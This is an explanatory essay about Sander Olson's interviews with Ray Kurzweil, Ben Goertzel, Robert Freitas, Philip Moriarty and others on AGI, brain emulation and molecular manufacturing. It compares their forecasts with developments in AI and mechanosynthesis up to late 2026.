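# Sander Olson's Next Big Future interviews on AI, nanotechnology and the future

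## Who is Sander Olson, and whom did Olson interview?

Sander Olson interviewed scientists, engineers and futurists for Next Big Future, Brian Wang's technology blog, from about 2009 to at least 2020. Before that, Olson interviewed people for several websites about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Guests included Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who popularised the idea of a technological singularity; Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has spent decades trying to build AI with the full range of human abilities; and Robert Freitas, who designs medical robots small enough to travel in the bloodstream, which no one can yet build. Most of the guests worked on technologies that did not exist yet, and Olson often asked them when those technologies would arrive.

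Olson left few traces outside the interviews. The earliest is a 2001 message to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. *Scientific American* had just published a special issue on the subject, and Olson pointed out that, apart from a short piece by the engineer Eric Drexler, its articles were mostly cool or hostile towards Drexler's idea of building things with molecular machines. Some years later, *An Interview With Robert Freitas*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, opened by thanking Olson for a tip about his own work. These traces suggest a well-read enthusiast who had taken a side in the argument, but they are thin evidence. No reliable biography of Olson seems to exist. The outlets printed Olson's name and questions but not his training, age or employer, so it would be rash to assume that anyone else found under the same name is the interviewer.

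### The ideas that the guests shared

Four ideas come up repeatedly in the interviews. They belong to different sciences, but much the same people followed all of them from about 2005 to 2013.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across the range of tasks that people can, at human level or above, whereas narrow AI does one kind of task. Kurzweil, who preferred the older name "strong AI" for AGI, told Olson (2006), in *Sander Olson Interviews Ray Kurzweil*, that the economy already depended on narrow AI to catch credit card fraud, read electrocardiograms and route phone calls. AGI mattered more to this circle because they expected it to speed up everything else. Kurzweil wrote of three coming revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and told Olson that "robotics" meant strong AI, which he considered the most influential of the three.

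The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In the usual account, a machine intelligent enough to understand its own source code improves that code, and the improved machine then does the same, faster or better, in a repeating loop. People who followed several technologies at once saw the singularity as the point where the separate trends met. Kurzweil took the metaphor from the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see, and added that nothing in his forecast actually becomes infinite. He had met the word only in the late 1990s. He credited the key ideas to Vernor Vinge, a writer and computer scientist, and a passing remark half a century earlier to the mathematician John von Neumann.

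Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain's structure and activity into a computer closely enough to reproduce the mind. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist whom Olson interviewed in 2011, prefers the term "substrate-independent mind", meaning one that can run on something other than a biological brain. Emulation has a different goal from Kurzweil's plan to "reverse-engineer" the brain. Kurzweil wanted to learn the principles by which the brain remembers, reasons and recognises patterns, and told Olson that this need not involve copying every dendrite (a branch through which a nerve cell receives signals). An emulation has to preserve what makes a particular person's brain their own. It attracted the same readers because it might produce human-level AI without anyone first having a theory of intelligence, and because it might let a person outlive the body.

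The fourth idea, molecular manufacturing, also called molecular nanotechnology, is a proposal to build products with atomic precision using molecular machines. Freitas's web page, *Robert A. Freitas Jr*, divides the problem into two parts. The first is positional assembly, in which a machine holds each component in a known place and moves it along a planned path until it joins the workpiece. This process is called mechanosynthesis when the machine forms chemical bonds by putting atoms or molecules where they are wanted. The second part is quantity. One tool placing a few atoms at a time would never finish an object large enough to see, so vast numbers of tools have to work in parallel, and the cheapest way to get them may be to have the machines build more machines. Freitas works mainly with diamondoid structures, which are made of diamond or similarly stiff, diamond-like material, partly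 because a small set of tool tips might be enough to make them.

The interviews also cover two rival designs for the finished machinery. A molecular assembler is a microscopic robot that builds things, including copies of itself. A nanofactory is a proposed desktop-sized machine that holds the tools in place and makes products. In *Interview with Robert A. Freitas Jr. Part 1*, Olson and Freitas (2005) discussed why the Foresight Institute had begun to talk more about nanofactories and less about assemblers. Freitas thought the difference was largely cosmetic, since the owner of either machine could soon use it to build the other. He illustrated both designs with large, crude replicators that already worked in laboratories. One moved around a table collecting parts for a copy of itself, like an assembler. The other was an anchored arm that took its parts from a store, like a nanofactory.

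All of this differs from the nanotechnology already on sale in 2006. Kurzweil told Olson that nanoparticles exploit the odd properties of very small objects, but that nobody builds them molecule by molecule.

People interested in AI had reason to care about nanotechnology, partly because each technology appeared in the plans for the others. Kurzweil expected nanorobots in the brain to supply virtual reality by replacing the signals from the senses. Olson asked Freitas about this in Nanotech.biz's *Interview with Robert A. Freitas Jr. Part 2* (2005), and Freitas answered that it was feasible and that Kurzweil had probably relied on Freitas's own earlier analyses. He also described a network of fibres inside the skull that could report the state of the brain to an outside computer as it changed, which is close to what someone trying to emulate a brain would want. Longevity was another motive.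 Freitas told Olson that he took up medical nanorobots after working out that they might arrive while his own generation was still alive.

Personal ties also linked AI and nanotechnology. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was Kurzweil's mentor and, by Kurzweil's account, the only person willing to supervise Drexler's thesis on nanotechnology. According to *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview in the human enhancement magazine h+, Kurzweil founded the Singularity Summit with Tyler Emerson and the investor Peter Thiel, and it first met at Stanford University in 2006. In 2009 he founded Singularity University with money from Google and NASA's Ames Research Center. Its short courses covered AI, robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology and forecasting, a range similar to the fields of Olson's guests.

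### The interviews and where they appeared

Olson's early interviews appeared on a few small websites. Nanotech.biz published the conversation with Freitas in two parts on consecutive days in November 2005. Freitas lists both parts under 6 October, which may be when he finished his answers. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group concerned with the effects of molecular manufacturing, then published the Kurzweil interview on its site. Kurzweil's own site, KurzweilAI.net, republished both interviews within days of each other in February 2006.

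Nanotechnology.com was a less durable outlet. Olson's interview there with Alexander Wissner-Gross, then a young researcher, went out in a company-sponsored email digest. The Foresight Institute reprinted it in a post titled *Nanotechnology*, explaining that it did not normally copy whole items but could not find this one on the web. Other interviews from those years may well have been lost along with the newsletters that carried them.

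The table gives the interviews that can be confirmed. Where a year is uncertain, the period is an inference from the outlet.

| Date | Guest | Field and main subject | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 November 2005 | Robert Freitas | Nanotechnology: molecular manufacturing (part 1), medical nanorobots (part 2) | Nanotech.biz |
| 9 February 2006 | Ray Kurzweil | Technology forecasting: the singularity, strong AI | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology |
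| Unconfirmed, probably before 2009 | Alexander Wissner-Gross | Nanotechnology: matter programmable to atomic precision | Nanotechnology.com |
| Unconfirmed, probably before 2009 | Robert Carlson | Unconfirmed | Nanotechnology.com |
| 2009 | Ben Goertzel | AI: AGI | Next Big Future |
| 2011 | Philip Moriarty | Physics: mechanosynthesis on silicon | Next Big Future |
| 2011 | Randal Koene | Neuroscience: substrate-independent minds | Next Big Future |
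| 2013 | Ben Goertzel | AI: AGI | Next Big Future |
| 2020 | Ben Goertzel | AI: AGI | Next Big Future |
| Unconfirmed, about 2009 or later | Henry Markram | Neuroscience: computer simulation of the brain | Next Big Future |
| Unconfirmed, about 2009 or later | Ralph Merkle | Nanotechnology: molecular manufacturing | Next Big Future |
| Unconfirmed, about 2009 or later | Robin Hanson | Economics | Next Big Future |
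| Unconfirmed, about 2009 or later | Jim Von Ehr | Nanotechnology business | Next Big Future |

That makes thirteen interviews with eleven people, counting the two-part Freitas interview as one. The true total is certainly higher. Next Big Future also mentions an interview with Richard Nebel, who worked on nuclear fusion, and a planned one with another fusion researcher, Eric Lerner. The 2020 interview refers to a 2015 conversation with Goertzel. Robin Hanson, the economist, is a different person from David Hanson, the roboticist.

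Goertzel is the only guest on the confirmed list whose main work was building AGI. He leads OpenCog, an open-source project in which several AI methods share one store of knowledge. His three appearances span eleven years, so he is the only guest whose expectations a reader can follow over time. More guests worked in nanotechnology, and several of them were close colleagues. Freitas had worked at Zyvex, the company Von Ehr founded, and wrote his book on self-replicating machines with Merkle, so agreement among these three is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

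Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, came from outside that group, and his interview drew the most notice. He had complained that nobody was testing Freitas and Merkle's proposals in a laboratory, and then got funding to start testing them himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, a post from the magazine of an engineers' association, drew on Olson's interview for an update on the work. The Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface video* recommended reading the full interview, although Moriarty doubted that anyone could scale the technique up to the factories and nanorobots that Foresight's supporters hoped for. Whatever Olson thought of the 2001 *Scientific American* issue, he was willing to interview a critic at length.

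### How Olson conducted them

A typical interview has a short introduction and then about ten to twenty questions, each answered in one or more paragraphs. Kurzweil got eleven questions, and Freitas got ten in each of two parts. Olson likes to open by asking about the guest's background and then how the guest came to the field, before moving briskly between subjects. Of the 31 questions to these two men, six ask when something will happen or what a given year will look like, and four ask what mainstream scientists or doctors make of the guest's ideas. Others are practical, as when Olson asked Kurzweil what advice he had for investors in nanotechnology companies and whether the American government was doing enough for the field.

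The printed text is not a plain transcript. Kurzweil says Olson had mentioned the hardware needed for strong AI, but it appears in none of the printed questions, so somebody cut or rewrote part of the exchange. Freitas seems to have written his answers. He cites journal pages, and in the middle of the second part of the Nanotech.biz interview he calls himself "the author", as if he had pasted in a passage from one of his papers. Olson asked him about the move from assemblers to desktop machines in both parts, with nearly the same preamble, and Freitas referred readers back to his first reply. That repetition is what one would expect if Olson had drawn up lists of questions in advance.

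This method is useful for learning what the guests believed, because they had room to state their positions carefully and probably time to correct them. It is much less useful as a test of those positions, because Olson rarely pressed the guests. He did raise objections. He asked Freitas whether the immune system would attack nanorobots, and reminded Kurzweil that most technological predictions had been wrong. But he usually moved on after one answer. When Olson raised the view of Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, that molecular manufacturing could not work, Freitas replied in Olson and Freitas that Smalley's arguments were fallacious and that experiments were refuting them one by one. Olson did not ask which experiments had answered which argument, and his next question was about a planning document.

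The introductions need more caution than the answers, because it is often unclear who wrote them. Wang evidently wrote some of those on Next Big Future, while others are unsigned. Praise for a guest or a claim that a breakthrough is near may be Wang's opinion, Olson's, or an adaptation of the guest's own publicity. The introduction to the Freitas interview clearly draws on his publicity. It credits him with the first detailed design study of a medical nanorobot in a mainstream peer-reviewed biomedical journal, in almost the same words as the biography on his own page. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was more explicit, printing Kurzweil's answers with a closing note that Olson had conducted the interview and that the opinions were not necessarily the center's.

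## When did Olson's guests expect human-level AI, and were they right?

Olson's guests predicted that human-level AI, or a human brain running on a computer, would arrive anywhere from 2019 to some time after 2110. The oldest prediction looks best as of the end of 2026. Kurzweil told Olson in 2006 that machines would reach human-level intelligence at the end of the 2020s.

The table gives each forecast in calendar years. The dates of the Markram and Robin Hanson interviews are uncertain, so their rows are calculated from about 2009. If either interview took place later, its forecast years would be later too.

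| Guest and interview | What the guest expected | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2006 | Human-level AI | About 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2006 | The singularity | 2040s |
| Goertzel, 2009 | AGI, with generous funding | 80% by 2019 |
| Goertzel, 2009 | AGI, with funding as it stood | 70% by 2029, 98% by 2039 |
| Goertzel, 2013 | Human-level AI, if projects got funding | By 2025 |
| Markram, about 2009 or later | Models of the human brain | About 2020 |
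| Koene, 2011 | Substrate-independent minds | 2031 to 2051 |
| Robin Hanson, about 2009 or later | Whole brain emulation | About 2040 |
| Robin Hanson, about 2009 or later | Hand-coded AGI | After about 2110 |

### Goertzel's three interviews

In 2009 Goertzel told Olson that AGI had an 80% chance of arriving within ten years with generous funding, and he thought about $3 million a year would be enough. At existing funding levels, he put the chance at 70% within 20 years and 98% within 30. Next Big Future's summary of the interview gives the 70% as 80%, which overstates his confidence that AGI would arrive by 2029.

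Goertzel was already using the ten-year figure before the first interview. In a 2026 podcast interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he recalled giving talks in about 2007 titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". When Olson repeated the figure to him in 2013, Goertzel forecast human-level AI by 2025, again on condition that projects got funding. His forecast date had moved six years later in the four years since their first interview.

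In 2013 Goertzel planned to get there by first building a robot with a toddler's intelligence, in a joint project with the roboticist David Hanson. A toddler knows little but learns from whatever it sees and handles, which was the ability AI most lacked. The partnership produced robots, including Sophia, the talking humanoid from Hanson's company, whose software team Goertzel led. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, from about mid-2025, he described a newer joint project called Mind Children. Its robot was three and a half feet tall, looked at people, talked and picked things up, and it rolled on wheels because it could not walk. Goertzel wanted to use it to teach and test early AGI systems. So in the year he had named for human-level AI, he had a toddler-sized robot but was still working on its intelligence. By then he thought a humanlike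 body was convenient but probably unnecessary, though it might help an AI understand people.

By 2020 the original ten years had passed, and Olson asked why OpenCog had failed to follow its 2011 roadmap. Goertzel blamed a lack of funding and said AGI would cost about $25 million, slightly less than the $30 million over ten years that his 2009 figure works out to. He also told Olson that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, was not on a path to AGI.

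### What the funding condition does to a forecast

A forecast like this is hard to refute because it covers only the case where the money arrives. The overall chance of AGI by 2019 is Goertzel's 80% multiplied by the chance of funding, plus the chance of AGI arriving without it. If the chance of funding was 10%, the funded route contributes only 8 percentage points. When 2019 came with neither the money nor AGI, Goertzel could fairly reply that nobody had tried the experiment. Even if somebody had funded it and AGI had still failed to appear, he had allowed a 20% chance of failure.

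Goertzel made roughly this defence in 2026. When Shapira suggested that he had been a decade early, he answered that people had not really tried until ChatGPT startled those who controlled the money. Shapira granted this but asked how Kurzweil had known that people would try just hard enough to arrive on time. Goertzel replied that Kurzweil was extending curves that already included people's habit of waiting for a technology to prove itself before they invest in it. That seems right, and it also shows what was wrong with "if we really, really try", because a forecast of when AGI will come has to include how hard people will try.

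The 2013 forecast is easier to test, but the result depends on whose projects count. If any AGI project counts, the forecast failed by Goertzel's own standard, because large companies had met its condition many times over by 2025 and he did not think they had succeeded. In August 2025, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*, he called OpenAI's latest model "a remarkable technical achievement" but denied that it was AGI. If only his own projects count, the forecast remains untested. In spring 2026, his *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* was still appealing for investors and senior staff for a new organisation.

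Goertzel's own comments on the Future of Life Institute Podcast give a better reason to doubt that $3 million a year would have been enough. He said the main change in AI had been scale, meaning far more computing power and data. In the mid-1990s he needed about three hours on a fast workstation to train a network of 35 neurons. He calculated then that evolutionary algorithms, which breed better and better solutions from a large population, needed populations orders of magnitude bigger than his computers could hold. Researchers in logic-based AI spent years choosing the best 500 premises for their systems because they could not reason over trillions, and he now considers that time wasted. If the old methods were that short of computing power, a small team with $3 million a year from 2009 would probably have been held back too. Goertzel still believes that humanity could have built AGI some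 years ago, but his example was a rational world government making it a priority from 1970, which would have had far more money to spend.

### The brain route

Other guests hoped to create a humanlike mind by copying the brain. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, was the most optimistic and planned to model the human brain within about a decade. Koene hoped for minds that could run on something other than a brain in 20 to 40 years. Robin Hanson, whose main interest was how copied minds would affect the economy, expected brain emulation in about 30 years and thought that writing an AGI by hand would take a century or more.

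Markram's date has passed, and whether anybody has met it depends on what counts as a model of the brain. Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer* that researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain in 2024, using 14,000 graphics chips and running at 1/120 of natural speed. But nobody could expect the model to think, because the researchers had to guess how the neurons connect. They worked from an MRI scan of one researcher's head that was far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

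Work on much smaller brains gives a better idea of where the field stands. Also in 2024, a group at Berkeley built a model of the fruit fly's brain from the wiring diagram of its roughly 140,000 neurons. When they fed simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced an act of feeding and grooming. The group had silenced most of the brain to get this result, and the model could not learn, court or fly. For the mouse, researchers have models of single regions, such as 50,000 neurons of the visual cortex, while the whole brain has 70 million.

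A lack of measurements holds brain emulation back more than a lack of computing power does. A chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm *C. elegans* has only about 300, yet nobody has a good emulation of the worm. To set a model neuron's properties, researchers need to record what the real one does, and the best recordings from the worm cover half its neurons for a few minutes.

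Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or young fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. His central guess for a human emulation falls near the end of Koene's range and several years after Robin Hanson's date, so Koene's and Hanson's forecasts have held up better than Markram's.

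However, Schons is forecasting a model of a generic human brain, whereas Koene wanted to copy a particular person's. Koene explained the difference to Olson in 2011, and it has become more important since. Researchers modelling a generic brain can fill a gap in one animal's recordings with measurements from another, but copying a person requires getting all the data from that individual, which is very hard. Researchers record activity from living tissue, but they trace the wiring by slicing up dead tissue. One team has spent more than $10 million since 2019 on collecting both kinds of data from larval zebrafish, and recorded 70,000 neurons in a single fish. Schons considers transferring a whole identity to a computer even more speculative than his late-2040s estimate.

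Kurzweil also expected AI to come from studying the brain, although he wanted to use its principles rather than copy it. He told Olson in 2006 that scientists would understand those principles within twenty years. That time is up, and they do not. He also expected a single chip to provide 10^16 instructions per second by 2020, which he thought was enough for one human brain. Schons estimates that even a simple neuron-by-neuron simulation would need about 10^19 operations per second, a thousand times more. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Kurzweil hoped to leave out much of the biological detail.

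### What arrived instead

Companies build the AI of 2026 by training very large neural networks to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, then training them further and connecting them to other software. This method neither copies the brain nor relies on hand-coding intelligence. Goertzel told Shapira that such models resemble the brain only slightly and that nobody foresaw the pattern of their abilities. Robin Hanson's estimate that hand-coded AGI would take a century has therefore not been disproved so far, but it didn't help predict when powerful AI would appear.

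Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has held up much better than his account of how we would get there, but his shorter-range forecasts are a reason not to give him too much credit. He told Olson that by 2015 people would have images projected onto their retinas and virtual assistants good enough to discuss a subject with. Most people still look at screens, and assistants of that quality reached the public only with ChatGPT in 2022. Trend curves, which Ralph Merkle also used when discussing nanotechnology with Olson, seem to predict the price of computing better than what people will do with it.

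People now disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might come to see the model as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman himself believes that OpenAI has reached it. A week later the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed and noted that none is generally accepted, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar puzzle worlds without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from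 one step to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Whether Goertzel's 2013 forecast was right depends on the definition of AGI. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford were already arguing in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. By their definition, Goertzel's forecast came true two years before its deadline. By Brockman's, it missed by less than a year. It is plainly wrong only under stricter definitions, including Goertzel's own.

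Goertzel has not changed his mind about language models since he dismissed GPT-3. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that they might take over 95% of human jobs and still fall short of AGI, because they lack the fundamental creativity that most jobs don't need. Anyone who defines AGI by the range of tasks it can do would consider such a system very nearly AGI. He also objects that developers train a model, freeze it and then use it, whereas a brain never stops learning. In his own design, Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, a language model supplies knowledge to a different central system. After using Astra, he told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

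Goertzel has a point about scale, since today's products wrap the language model in a great deal of other software. He cited to Shapira the 600,000 lines of code that leaked from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. But the language model is still at the centre of these products, where he thinks it should not be. In spring 2026 he wrote that progress from scaling had flattened, with ten times the computing power bringing only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks. The results of the following autumn suggest that the field was not slowing down, though nobody can say how much of the improvement came from scale.

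Goertzel's current dates for AGI are close together. In January, he gave 2027 or 2028 as his best guess in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026). In the spring he thought AGI was possible in 12 to 18 months but said it could easily take 36 to 48. He told Shapira that Kurzweil's 2029 was still a good estimate, give or take a few years. In 2009 he also gave 2029 a 70% chance, assuming that funding would not improve. He expects AI to become far more capable than people within about a year of AGI, whereas Kurzweil allowed until the 2040s.

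### Go and hard theorems

In 2013 Goertzel also gave Olson two milestones, which are easier to check than a date. They were mastering the board game Go and proving hard theorems without close human guidance. He said both would mean more than Watson, the IBM system that had beaten champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

Three years later, in 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so narrow AI was enough to pass the test.

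The theorems did not come until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. According to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026), the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, verified it.

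Alpöge supplied the strategy and Claude did most of the proving, according to Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding full-scale problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. He credited Claude with dozens of steps that left him in awe, including a surprising choice central to the argument. The theorem is much harder than any that Goertzel's milestone required, but Claude proved it a little less independently than Goertzel asked for. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the same division of labour across that month's results, with people still setting the agenda and supplying the initial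 strategies.

Some sceptics have already moved on to a harder test. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who told him, less than a week after the news, that AI lacks real creativity because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Goertzel was making a similar-sounding complaint about creativity well before the proof, so he did not invent it to explain the result away, but it is a much vaguer standard than the two he gave Olson.

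Goertzel also anticipated AI's progress in mathematics. In January he predicted that AI would contribute to long-unsolved problems during 2026, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems, one of which is the Riemann hypothesis. A week before the announcement, the forecasters Mowshowitz cites still expected a proof in about 2035.

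## What did Olson's guests say about building things atom by atom?

Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and Jim Von Ehr told Olson that molecular manufacturing might arrive between 2020 and 2030. Philip Moriarty, who was trying the first steps in a laboratory, was much more doubtful. At the end of 2026 nobody has a nanofactory, but a team that includes Freitas and Merkle can put a few carbon atoms exactly where it wants them on a piece of silicon.

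### How mechanosynthesis works

Mechanosynthesis puts molecules where they are wanted, whereas ordinary chemistry relies on them colliding by chance in a liquid or gas. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose research network that Freitas and Merkle started in 2000, describes a repeating cycle for building diamond. A tool moves up to the workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, and withdraws to recharge. Thousands of repetitions would build a part with every atom in its planned place.

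The simplest operation is removing a hydrogen atom. Hydrogen often coats the surface of silicon or diamond and stops it reacting, so a builder has to clear a space before adding anything. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a hydrogen atom has about 2 electronvolts less energy on the tool's carbon tip than on silicon, so the transfer releases energy. But when the tool is too far away, the atom would have to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, far more than heat can supply at the very low temperatures used. The barrier shrinks as the tool approaches and finally disappears, and the atom moves across.

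Adding atoms is harder because the tool has to release them. A chemical bond holds the load to the tool, and a second bond forms when the load touches the workpiece. When the tool pulls back, one of the bonds has to break. If the wrong one breaks, the tool keeps its load or tears a piece out of the workpiece. Richard Smalley called this the "sticky fingers" problem. He also raised a "fat fingers" problem, that a reaction involves too many atoms for a machine to control all at once. Drexler replied that a tool could carry a bonded group of atoms and did not need a separate finger for each atom.

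### What Freitas wanted it for

In the second Nanotech.biz interview, Freitas described several designs for medical nanorobots, including the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell, and the microbivore, an artificial white blood cell two or three thousandths of a millimetre across. He expected microbivores to clear the worst blood infections in minutes to hours, whereas antibiotics can take weeks, and to eat drug-resistant bacteria as easily as other bacteria. He thought almost the only incurable condition would be brain damage that destroyed unique information the patient had not backed up.

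He acknowledged that his designs were only studies of whether the idea could work. He said nobody had an atom-by-atom plan for even the simplest of them, the respirocyte, which would contain 18 billion atoms.

Freitas told Olson he would be "shocked" if the first laboratory demonstration of diamond mechanosynthesis took more than ten years, and unsurprised if it took five. He expected it to silence anyone who called the process impossible and to bring in "legions of graduate students". He also thought the 2020s might become known as the "Decade of Medical Nanorobots", and that the machines would dominate medicine by mid-century.

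### Diamond first or DNA first

Freitas and Merkle wanted to build diamondoid parts directly. In a 2010 interview, Olson pointed out to Merkle that Drexler preferred to start with folded DNA and other molecules, and asked whether the diamond route was riskier.

DNA is an attractive starting point because its strands stick together according to their sequence. A chemist can design sequences that fold into a planned shape and make enormous numbers of copies at once in water. These shapes could hold other molecules in position and help build stiffer machinery in stages. Drexler had made the first detailed case for diamondoid machines in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, so he and Merkle disagreed more about how to start than about the eventual goal.

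The Nanofactory Collaboration argues that DNA is a detour, because machines made of it could never build products approaching the strength, stiffness or heat tolerance of diamondoid ones. The group also cites a 2006 review by the US National Research Council, which judged that self-assembly alone was unlikely to produce complex objects in large quantities, because the chance of an error rises with the number of parts. But the review also found no experiments that could support a reliable prediction about the more elaborate methods, and it recommended doing some. On the evidence of 2010, the diamond route looks riskier, because chemists were already folding DNA into shapes while nobody had managed the first step on diamond.

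Olson questioned Merkle more closely than Freitas, asking him about the lack of experiments, the need for a vacuum, errors caused by radiation and the speed of assembly. A vacuum protects the bare tool tip, which will react with any stray molecule that reaches it. Freitas and Merkle's group usually assumes an ultra-high vacuum, though it does not rule out an unreactive fluid. Radiation can damage a part that needs every atom in place, and Merkle's answer was to include redundant parts so that a machine keeps working after some fail. Redundancy is normal engineering practice and a reasonable answer for a finished product, but it helps less with mistakes made during construction, which can spoil the spare parts too.

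Merkle took his figure of one placement per microsecond from *Nanosystems*, in which Drexler analyzed machines that nobody had built. At that rate, a single tool makes 86.4 billion placements in 24 hours, compared with 86.4 million at one per millisecond. If each placement adds one atom, the faster tool would need five hours to build a respirocyte and the slower one about seven months. Even the faster tool would take more than a billion years to build one gram of diamond, so the plans depend on tools working in parallel.

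Merkle thought that whether nanofactories arrived by 2030 depended on focus and money, much as Goertzel said of AGI.

### Moriarty's experiments and Von Ehr's blocks

In 2007 Freitas and Merkle finished a three-year computer study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools for building diamond and related materials. Moriarty's job was to test whether any of them worked. His experiments began in October 2008 with about $3 million in funding for five years, and the plan was to make the first of the proposed tools.

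By the time Olson interviewed Moriarty in 2011, the work on diamond was going badly, though the work on silicon was going better. Moriarty has since explained that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Part of the trouble was the microscope's tip. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface, which coats it with silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces also took much more work to prepare. The computer study dealt with the chemistry and could not have revealed practical problems like these.

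Moriarty told Olson that he was still sceptical of the idea that any material could be used to build large objects atom by atom. He thought Drexler had chosen the materials in *Nanosystems* carefully and cleverly, but could not see why people then extended the argument to nearly the whole periodic table. He also thought Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis. He is a more useful critic than Smalley because he accepted the part of the theory he considered sound.

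IEEE Spectrum took the interview as a sign of slow progress. Moriarty hoped that by 2040 a computer could build nanostructures without a human operator, and the magazine contrasted this with Kurzweil's suggestion that people could flood their brains with nanobots around 2030. The comparison is fair, since computers would have to build simple structures automatically well before anyone could make working nanobots.

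Von Ehr was far more hopeful. *Zyvex founder Jim Von Ehr*, Peterson's notice for the Foresight Institute, quotes his forecast that Zyvex would make "simple, blocklike objects" within five years. The company would then assemble the blocks into more complicated things under computer control, an approach he called "digital matter". Although he said he was uncomfortable making specific predictions, he predicted rudimentary molecular manufacturing systems by 2020. He compared the likely growth after that to the rise of the integrated circuit.

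Mihail Roco, the senior adviser for nanotechnology at the US National Science Foundation, told Olson in a 2006 interview for NanoWeek that advanced applications such as artificial organs and nanorobotic systems would probably take 10 to 30 years.

### What researchers can do now

The newest experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. They use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally maps a surface by moving a sharp metal needle over it and measuring a tiny electric current. Researchers rarely know exactly which atoms are at the needle's tip, so the needle is an unreliable chemical tool. Barrera and colleagues inverted the arrangement by standing tall molecules on the lower surface and moving a flat silicon chip, the workpiece, above them. Each molecule produces an image of the chip and can react with it.

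The tool molecule is a small diamond-like cage on three legs, with two carbon atoms on top under a protective iodine atom. The researchers find a molecule standing upright, knock off the iodine with a voltage and line up the bare carbon with their target. They then turn the voltage off and bring the two surfaces together, going 50 picometres deeper at each attempt, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each attempt they take another image to see whether anything has changed, and at the end they check the result with a fresh molecule. They removed single hydrogen atoms this way in 27 of 28 trials.

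In May 2026 the company reported adding carbon. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe clearing two hydrogen atoms from the silicon and putting a pair of carbon atoms in the gap, which succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts. They arranged nine pairs in an X. They also made a chain of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair to one already in place.

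Making two such chains side by side took four steps, with success rates between 84% and 97%. Multiplying those rates gives about a 70% chance of finishing without a mistake. Even at 97% a step, a tool would complete 100 steps without an error only about one time in 20, and a useful machine part would need far more steps.

The team has begun to address errors. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, where it added carbon only 54% of the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then made a version with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom in the cage. It removed silicon in all 163 trials, 100 of them at 77 kelvin (−196 °C), which is much easier to maintain than the 4 kelvin of the other experiments. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they removed it.

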